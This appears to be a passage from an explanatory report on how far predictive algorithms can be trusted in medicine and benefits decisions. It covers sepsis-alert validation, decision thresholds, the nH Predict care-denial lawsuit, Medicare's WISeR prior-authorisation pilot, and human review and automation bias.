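The per-patient figure suits a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list once and keep them there, but if every alert interrupts a nurse, the per-prediction figure is closer to what the nurse will experience.

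### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the Mass General Brigham result in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran a localised version 2 on 198,494 visits and compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. All three require organ damage, but they differ in what other evidence they require.

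| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Judging hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns use thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. A hospital could honestly report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same scores on the same patients. The scores rank patients best under SEP-1, but a smaller share of alerts are correct than under Sepsis-3, mainly because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3.

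None of the three definitions identifies exactly who had sepsis. A doctor's careful review of each file would come closest, but it is too slow for 200,000 visits. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require cultures and antibiotics, so they miss patients with sepsis whose doctors never treated them for it. If the alarm flagged such a patient, the study would record a false alert. Some of the false alerts in this research may therefore be cases where the alarm was most needed, though nobody knows how many.

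Dutta and colleagues also repeated the leakage test. Counting only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures made little or no difference under any definition of sepsis. Counting only scores from before the first lactate test reduced the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although another measure, summarising the share of correct alerts across thresholds, improved. They conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. This conclusion is too favourable to the model if ordering a lactate test is a sign that clinicians suspect sepsis, as their method assumes.

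The model's accuracy also varied by department. Over eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. A hospital that tests the alarm in its emergency department therefore can't assume it will be as accurate on the wards or in intensive care.

### Whether patients do better

The best evidence that the alarm helps patients comes from version 1. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, describes a randomised comparison in MetroHealth's emergency department, where doctors and pharmacists saw the warning for some patients but not others. Among the 598 patients who had sepsis, the typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Patients with the warning also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1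 days against 22.5), according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such trials. Deaths in hospital did not differ significantly, as Hospital Healthcare notes.

Epic (2021) cited this study as evidence that its system leads to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. That is accurate, though the pharmacists may deserve much of the credit. A pharmacist who sees the warning can get the drug ready, which helps even when the doctor already suspects sepsis. An alarm that leakage makes useless for finding missed patients may therefore still speed up treatment for patients already suspected of having sepsis. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which version 1 did not change how soon patients got antibiotics.

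A more accurate alarm does not always save more time. The same review describes a Thai hospital's trial of a different sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.93. The model cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. Staff there were already fast, so even an accurate alarm could save little time.

One study reported a much larger benefit from Epic's model, finding that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this result. The study compared patients before and after the launch and used billing codes to identify sepsis, so staff watching for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases. Suppose a hospital had 100 serious cases and 20 deaths before the launch. Afterwards it again has 100 serious cases and 20 deaths, but staff also record 50 mild cases with 1 death. The death rate falls from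 20% to 14%, even though the alarm has saved nobody.

For version 2, none of the studies here measured whether patients fared better.

### What a local test can settle

Epic and its critics now agree that each hospital should test the model on its own patients. When the review by Patel and colleagues appeared, Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the studies reviewed concerned first-generation models and that it already advised customers to validate models locally. It also pointed to the four-system study of version 2. The reply is fair about accuracy, but it doesn't help organisations still running version 1, and the four-system study includes a warning about the number of false alerts.

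The safest way to test locally is a silent trial, in which the software scores real patients as they arrive but staff do not see the results. Tufts and Mass General Brigham both did this. Because nobody acts on the scores, the alarm cannot change the treatment or the record that researchers later check it against. The hospital can try every threshold on the same patients, count how many alerts each ward would have received, and compare the model's performance across age groups and departments. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 but 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

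If 3.3% of visits involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 30,000 visits to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 3 percentage points. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for localisation, which would take a small hospital with 10,000 visits a year three and a half years to collect.

A silent trial does not remove leakage, because doctors still order tests and antibiotics as usual and the model still receives the results. The hospital therefore has to assess scores from before the first order separately. It also has to choose a definition of sepsis and a way of counting alerts before it sees the trial's results, or it can pick whichever combination looks best. Because the trial covers only one period, a new laboratory system, a retrained model or a change in when doctors order cultures is a reason to repeat it.

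A silent trial also cannot show how nurses will respond to the alerts, whether treatment will start sooner, or how many people without sepsis will get antibiotics they do not need. To find out, a hospital has to switch the alerts on for randomly chosen patients and not for others, as MetroHealth did. A few hundred patients with sepsis were enough there to detect a 42-minute difference in the wait for antibiotics, but a trial would need about 27,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 patients with sepsis in just over a year, so it would need about 15 years to run such a trial alone.

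## How do the purpose of a decision and the cost of an error change what can be trusted?

Even when a hospital or agency has measured a model's accuracy well, how far it should trust an output depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. It can use a short calculation to turn those harms into the probability at which someone should act.

### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability *p* of having a disease, and a doctor must decide whether to treat it. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive, with a cost of C_FP. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a false negative, with a cost of C_FN. Among many patients with the same *p*, the average costs per patient are

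cost of treating = (1 − *p*) × C_FP

cost of not treating = *p* × C_FN

Treating is better when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN. Rearranging gives the rule:

act when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the doctor does not have to express either of them in money.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 20 times as high | 5% |
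| 9 times as high | 10% |
| The same | 50% |
| One-twentieth as high | 95% |

Every threshold implies a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, even if nobody wrote it down. Surgeons who use the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours treat a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessarily thorough operation.

The cost of a miss, C_FN, is only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a treatment works for half of the sick patients, C_FN is half what it would be if the treatment worked for all of them, and a threshold of 5% rises to 9%. An agency that ignores how well its help works will set the threshold too low.

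The rule applies to each person's own probability, and an average over everyone flagged can hide people who fall below the threshold. Suppose an agency must be at least 95% sure of fraud before it stops a payment. It flags 900 claimants with a 99% chance of fraud and 100 with a 60% chance. About 95% of the flags are correct (the positive predictive value), but the agency should not stop payments to the 100 claimants at 60%. The rule also works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

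This reasoning comes from statistical decision theory. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, credits the underlying argument to Abraham Wald in 1945. The blog post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) defends the theory as a benchmark for judging real decisions, while accepting the common objection that real people have incomplete information and no clear idea of how they would weigh one harm against another. Rough estimates of the relative harms are often enough. If a doctor thinks a miss is between 10 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold for treatment lies between 2% and 9%, so a patient with a 30% risk should get the treatment either way.

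### One score, two uses

Suppose a benefits agency's model finds 100 claimants who each have a 30% chance of having understated their income. The agency could phone them and offer help with the form, or it could accuse them of fraud and stop their payments. The costs below are invented.

| Action | Cost of each mistake | Total cost if the agency acts on all 100 | Total cost if it leaves them alone |
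|---|---|---|---|
| Offer help | Needless call: 1. Uncorrected error: 20. | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30 × 20 = 600 |
| Accuse of fraud | False accusation: 20. Missed fraud: 1. | 70 × 20 = 1,400 | 30 × 1 = 30 |

The score is easily good enough for the phone call but far too unreliable for the accusation. The accusation is even less justified than the table shows, because some of the 30 people who understated their income made an honest mistake.

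An agency can often check a case before deciding. Suppose that wrongly stopping a payment does £2,000 of harm, missing a fraud costs £1,000, and a check costs £50 and is always right. Without the check, the agency should stop a payment when the probability of fraud is above 67%. With it, the agency should pay at once below 5%, stop at once above 97.5%, and check every case in between. Real checks are sometimes wrong, which narrows that middle range, but a cheap and fairly good check still removes most of the need to act on a score alone.

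### Reversibility, scale and who pays

A mistake does less harm if someone corrects it quickly. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment does £100 of harm if the claimant appeals and gets it back within days, and £2,000 if the claimant never appeals. An official who assumes that everyone will appeal would stop payments above a probability of 9%. If only 20% appeal, the average harm is £1,620 and the threshold should be 62%. A right of appeal therefore justifies a lower threshold only to the extent that people use it successfully. Even a successful appeal cannot undo some harm, such as an eviction that followed a stopped payment or an operation that has already been performed.

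Scale matters because software repeats its mistakes. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 good applicant in 100,000 will get five refusals. If all five use the same model, 1 in 10 will. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second case an applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses cannot get a loan from the other four.

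The formula also leaves open whose costs to count. An insurer that refuses to pay for a $5,000 stay in a nursing home saves $5,000 whether or not the patient needs the stay. If the insurer counted only what it spends on care, the probability would drop out of the calculation and the insurer would refuse everyone. Accuracy matters to the insurer because of the law, the prospect of appeals and fines, and the fear of losing customers.

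### The case against predictive optimization

Setting a threshold assumes that predicting a person's future is a sound basis for deciding what happens to them. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that it usually is not. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing a decision on the prediction, as courts do with COMPAS.

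Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. In *AI cannot predict the future*, the researchers report how they tested those claims. They read 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of data-science competitions, found 47 systems in real use, and checked the eight most consequential against seven criticisms drawn from more than 100 papers. The criticisms include several faults described earlier, such as poor proxies, distribution shift and good predictions that lead to bad decisions. Another is that people often have no effective way to contest the result.

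Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws are hard to fix with better technology and cancel out the promised benefits. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws. In the journal version (2024), they argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", by the standards its developers claim to meet.

The researchers chose the eight systems for their importance, so the study is good evidence that the flaws are common where the stakes are high, but weaker evidence about the other 39. Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right for a system used to jail people or cut off their care, but it is too demanding for one used to choose whom to phone with an offer of help, where most errors do little harm and are easy to correct.

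### The reply that people also err

Defenders of algorithms answer that someone or something has to make the decision, and that people often decide less well than algorithms do. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht argues that critics compare AI with an ideal when they should compare it with human decision-makers. His example is asylum seekers in Canada, who wait about four years for a decision. Delay also harms people, and a comparison that counts only wrong decisions leaves out that harm.

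Statistical rules can predict well, and often do at least as well as experts. Recht describes a 1928 study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men seeking parole in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht also describes two later reviews of research comparing statistical rules with expert judgement. In one, which covered 136 predictions, the rules were clearly better in 46% of cases, about as good in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. The other covered 48 predictions and favoured the rules in 52% and the experts in 10%.

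*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as summarised in *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), the best 10% did better, apparently because they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. A study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, reported in The Jerusalem Post, estimated that replacing judges with an algorithmic rule would improve pretrial outcomes by 20%. These results do not apply to every tool. In Dane County, automatically following the risk score would have led to worse decisions than the judge's.

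Recht accepts the evidence but explains why the rules win so often. In the studies, people and rules get the same data, choose from a few possible answers and are judged on their average performance. A statistical rule is designed to do well on exactly that test. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who made the case for such rules in 1954, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A person would notice the broken leg and make an exception. Over thousands of cases, however, people also make many bad exceptions, which lower their average.

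An algorithm that is more accurate than a human shouldn't be rejected merely because it makes mistakes, but it may still be too unreliable for a decision that requires near certainty. Suppose a model's fraud accusations are right 60% of the time and an official's are right 45% of the time. If stopping a family's income requires 95% certainty, neither accusation is enough, and the agency should investigate first. Comparing only the model and the official tends to leave out that option.

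### nH Predict and the nursing-home stay

These questions are now disputed most in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people. About half of its members get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, some patients need a few weeks of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer pays only while they meet Medicare's criteria.

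A company called naviHealth, now part of UnitedHealth, manages such stays for several insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with past patients and forecasts how much she will recover, where she will go next and how long she will stay. Its database covers about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

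A forecast that a patient will need 17 days of care is useful for planning. The family can arrange a carer and change the date if recovery is slow. The same forecast makes a poor limit on payment, even if it is accurate on average. Suppose that of 100 patients with a 17-day forecast, half need 12 days and half need 22. If everyone stays as long as necessary, the average stay is 17 days. If payment stops at day 17, 50 patients each lose five days of care and the average stay falls to 14.5 days. A model retrained on those records would then forecast 14.5 days for the next similar patient.

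The news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had turned its forecast into something close to a limit. The company first told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT's own summary of the series, *Denied by AI*, describes the requirement as an overall target, which would still let individual stays vary, but it also reports that employees had to follow the forecasts almost exactly or risk losing their jobs.

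The 16.6-day forecast was for a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, was another naviHealth client. STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast while arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Payment was denied two days later.

UnitedHealth gives a very different account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing. It describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's discharge. Nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators also use it to help decide when to review a patient's stay. They can approve care, but only physicians can deny it. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool's forecast. It adds that in May 2023 care coordinators stopped using the tool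 for prior authorisation, the approval of care before it starts.

Both accounts could be partly true. Even if physicians make every denial, a shorter forecast could bring an earlier review, and with it an earlier chance of denial. The Walter records are hard to reconcile with a claim that naviHealth's physicians never relied on the forecast, but one case involving another insurer cannot show what usually happened to UnitedHealth's members. (Whether a physician's review catches a bad forecast is a separate question.)

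The dispute is now in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to Healthcare Dive's summary of the lawsuit, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice, and his family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died the following year. The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is about whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

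In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, why the company developed it and how naviHealth rewarded its staff. The order left open whether the tool decides coverage. It also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase alone does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of stricter management.

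The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The public may not learn how accurate the forecasts are, even after a verdict. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's data or source code, and the documents it does produce will not be public (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*).

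### What appeals reveal about denials

News stories often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, that figure comes from the lawsuit and is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures were right, the share of all denials that were mistaken could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%.

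The health department's inspector general published better data in June 2026, in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). The report covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It includes 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

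For every 1,000 denials, the figures work out as follows.

| What happened | Denials | Mistaken, at the least | Mistaken, at the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| Appealed and upheld | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Never appealed | 820 | 0 | 820 |
| Total | 1,000 | 171 | 991 |

Somewhere between 17% and 99% of the denials are therefore mistaken. In general, if *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, the range runs from *a* × *r* to *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). Its width, here 82 percentage points, depends only on the share of denials that people appeal. As with the refused loans, more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

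The appeal figures don't justify narrowing the range by assuming that the other 820 denials were like the 180. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would make mistakes rarer among the rest. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal. If half of the 820 were mistaken, the overall share of mistaken denials would be 58%, but the figures don't support that guess over any other.

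Even the 17% figure is correct only if every appeal reached the right answer. A doctor may supply a missing document on appeal, and the first reviewer may have been right to refuse without it. An insurer may also give in because contesting the appeal would cost more than paying the claim. A denial caused by a missing document is still wrongful from the point of view of a patient who needed the care, but preventing it requires better paperwork rather than a better model.

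The inspector general is right to conclude only that some people did not at first get care they needed and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern. Insurers denied 1,200 of every 10,000 requests and later reversed about 205. Even that is serious, because it means at least 2% of patients seeking admission probably faced a wrongful denial while waiting to leave hospital.

Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials. For inpatient rehabilitation, another kind of facility, the American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that the rate ranged from 14% to 86%. A low rate could mean that the insurer made few mistakes or that it refused to admit them, since an insurer that rejected every appeal would have a rate of zero.

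#### Was AI to blame?

The inspector general's report singles out naviHealth, which handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. The report does not attribute denials to AI. But because one contractor handled half the requests, any bad practice there would affect a very large number of patients, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

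Two details count against blaming nH Predict for these figures. UnitedHealth says care coordinators had stopped using the tool for prior authorisation a year before the period under review. naviHealth's highest denial rates were also for other facilities, at 73% for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's. The Minnesota court accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that it does not use nH Predict at either. If that is right, something else explains those denials, such as strict criteria, pressure on staff or requests that did not qualify. Neither detail disproves the lawsuit's claims about the tool, which are mostly about cutting short stays that had already begun.

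### WISeR and the price of a denial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot in six states. Under the pilot, technology companies use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including knee surgery for arthritis, steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds.

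The WISeR model's aim is reasonable. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that these treatments have a record of fraud and overuse and can harm patients who do not need them. The model excludes emergencies. An unnecessary operation is also a serious error, and patients seldom appeal it.

The vendors receive a share of the savings from their reviews, up to 20% according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the programme's records. The US Government Accountability Office found that CMS calculates their pay from requests that "did not result in a paid claim" (reported in Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Vendors therefore have a direct financial interest in denying requests, while patients bear most of the harm from a mistaken denial.

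CMS has tried to correct this with several safeguards.

- A qualified clinician must review every denial.
- Vendors lose their payment if a patient or doctor wins an appeal over the claim.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the vendor pays for processing it.
- CMS audits decisions, lowers the pay of vendors with poor quality scores and can remove a vendor that is often wrong.

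The loss of pay on appeal is a weaker penalty than it looks, because only a denied claim can be appealed, and a claim exists only if the doctor performs the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay. A patient who gives up after the first refusal has nothing to appeal, and the vendor can keep its share of the savings.

The quality penalty may also be too small. A low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF. Suppose a vendor earns $200 for each denial and makes 4,000 correct ones, for $800,000. It also makes 1,000 mistaken denials, and appeals reverse 170 of them. The other 830 bring in $166,000. A 10% penalty reduces the total from $966,000 to $869,400, which is still $69,400 more than the vendor would have earned without the mistakes. This example leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions and the risk of expulsion, either of which could make the mistakes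 unprofitable.

#### The first months

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports widespread delays and denials at the start of the program, based on the first 1,000 pages of records EFF obtained. Vendors are supposed to respond within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

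Those counts do not show how many denials were wrong. CMS chose treatments that it believed doctors were overusing, so a high denial rate could mean that the programme was working, but it could equally mean that vendors were refusing care for profit. CMS had doubts about Virtix and, according to Hanson, wrote to the company in March about "denial patterns that raise questions".

The evidence of delay is stronger, because delay can be measured from the dates on requests, without medical judgement. CMS told the New Jersey vendor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. Doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*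 (Tahir, 2026). A measure of accuracy would count an approval after 83 days as correct, though the patient may have been in pain the whole time.

One vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and said it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. Automatic approval may have let some wasteful treatment through, but when a system fails, wasting money is usually better than withholding care. Doctors in Ohio, where Innovaccer handles the requests, still complained of waiting weeks for an answer.

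Most of this evidence comes from the first three months, and the vendors that replied to CMS blamed a rushed start. Genzeon said it had dealt with most causes of its backlog, and Zyter, the Arizona vendor, said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. Hanson notes that the letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care. Congress has not settled the programme's future. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a bill to cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

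### Auditing a random sample

The quickest way to find out how many denials are mistaken is to have independent doctors decide a random sample of them again. A random sample includes patients who never appealed in their proper proportion. If the doctors judge 30% of 400 denials mistaken, the true figure is probably between 25% and 35%. The appeals in the inspector general's report came from far more denials, but they only narrowed the figure to between 17% and 99%.

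A random sample can also include approvals, which nobody appeals. CMS created WISeR because it believed Medicare was paying for too much unnecessary treatment, and only by checking approvals can it measure how much of that treatment the vendors still approve. With error rates for both approvals and denials, the agency can tell whether stricter reviews are preventing waste or only shifting costs to patients.

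An audit can reveal the threshold that reviewers are using. Suppose the doctors re-examine 100 requests that a vendor narrowly denied, and find that 60 were unnecessary and 40 were justified. The vendor is denying care when there is a 60% chance that it is unnecessary. By the rule for thresholds, that is right only if a wrongful denial is 1.5 times as bad as a wasteful approval. Anyone who thinks it is four times as bad should want a threshold of 80%.

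The second review needs the same care as any check on labels, and the doctors doing it should work for neither the vendor nor the hospital seeking payment. The audit also has to check whether the patient met Medicare's criteria, as well as whether the vendor followed its own procedure. The VA's quality checks were weak because they covered only whether procedure was followed.

Comparing vendors, treatments or groups of patients requires a separate sample for each. The inspector general found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. A sample of 400 from all denials might include too few of these residents to show whether the gap was justified, so an auditor should sample more of them and weight the results to correct for it.

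Random audits can also change a vendor's incentives if the fines are large enough to make up for the mistakes the audits miss. If auditors check 2% of denials and each mistaken denial earns the vendor $200, the fine for each mistake they find must exceed $10,000 to make mistaken denials unprofitable. CMS already plans to audit WISeR vendors. For Medicare Advantage, the inspector general has recommended that CMS regularly collect data on every request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it, which would give auditors the list they need to draw a random sample.

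## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Audits find errors after they have done harm. To stop errors earlier, most organisations have a person review the software's output before a decision is made. Medicare, for example, requires a clinician to review every denial. How many errors the reviewer can catch depends partly on their role.

| Degree of oversight | Example | Errors the person can catch |
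|---|---|---|
| Decides, with the output as advice | A judge sees a risk score before setting bail | Any, if the judge knows something the score leaves out |
| Approves each output | A doctor signs denials that software has drafted | Any, if the doctor goes back to the patient's file |
| Watches and can intervene | A safety driver sits in a self-driving car | Those the driver notices in time |
| Hears appeals | An official reconsiders a refused benefit | Only those that someone complains about |

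### How a review can add errors

A reviewer can let a wrong output through or overturn a right one. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases, with a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 4% of correct outputs.

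| | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 120 |
| Right outputs overturned | 38 | 28 |
| Errors after review | 68 | 208 |

The same reviewer cuts the weaker system's error rate from 30% to 20.8% but raises the better system's from 5% to 6.8%. Review lowers the error rate only if more than half of the overrides are correct, and for the better system only 20 of 58 are. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer helps only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one, while at 30% a little over twice as likely is enough. Upgrading the software can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if the reviewer works as before.

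The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision. If there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer may spot a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one. The formula also counts all errors equally, which may be a mistake. Suppose the 1,000 cases are all refusals of benefits, and the reviewer can only turn a refusal into a payment. If the reviewer reverses 20 wrongful refusals but also makes 38 wrongful payments, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

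### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

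When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One of the experiments tested different tasks with the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
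| Identify birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors in every 100 cases on both tasks. The combination reached 90% on the birds, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it. That would explain the pattern, but it would also mean that review works worst where the software most outperforms its reviewers.

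The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most high-stakes decisions. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the figures may be wrong. But the update's results agree closely with the original's, even though the two share almost no studies.

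If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant result is that AI usually helps that person. If an agency keeps a person only to improve on the software's accuracy, the second result is a warning. Neither average can be used to predict what will happen in a particular office, because results varied greatly between experiments. The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that comparison was exploratory.

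### Automation bias

Some experiments measure *d* directly by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

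| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, and all three groups did not follow about a fifth of the correct ones. In the experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. With these figures, the formula gives a final error rate of 38% for the inexperienced group, which is worse than the 30% they would get by following every suggestion, and 29% for the very experienced group, which is barely better.

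The experiment used a simulated system with an error rate of 30%, which is probably much higher than that of a product a hospital would buy. The result is evidence about how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, but it is a poor estimate of how often radiologists miss cancers in practice.

Doctors trained in AI are also vulnerable to its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course worked through six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases.

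The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The gap of 11.6 points is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the first group scored about 23 points lower on the three with flawed advice. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured how much the errors lowered scores but could not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

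The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

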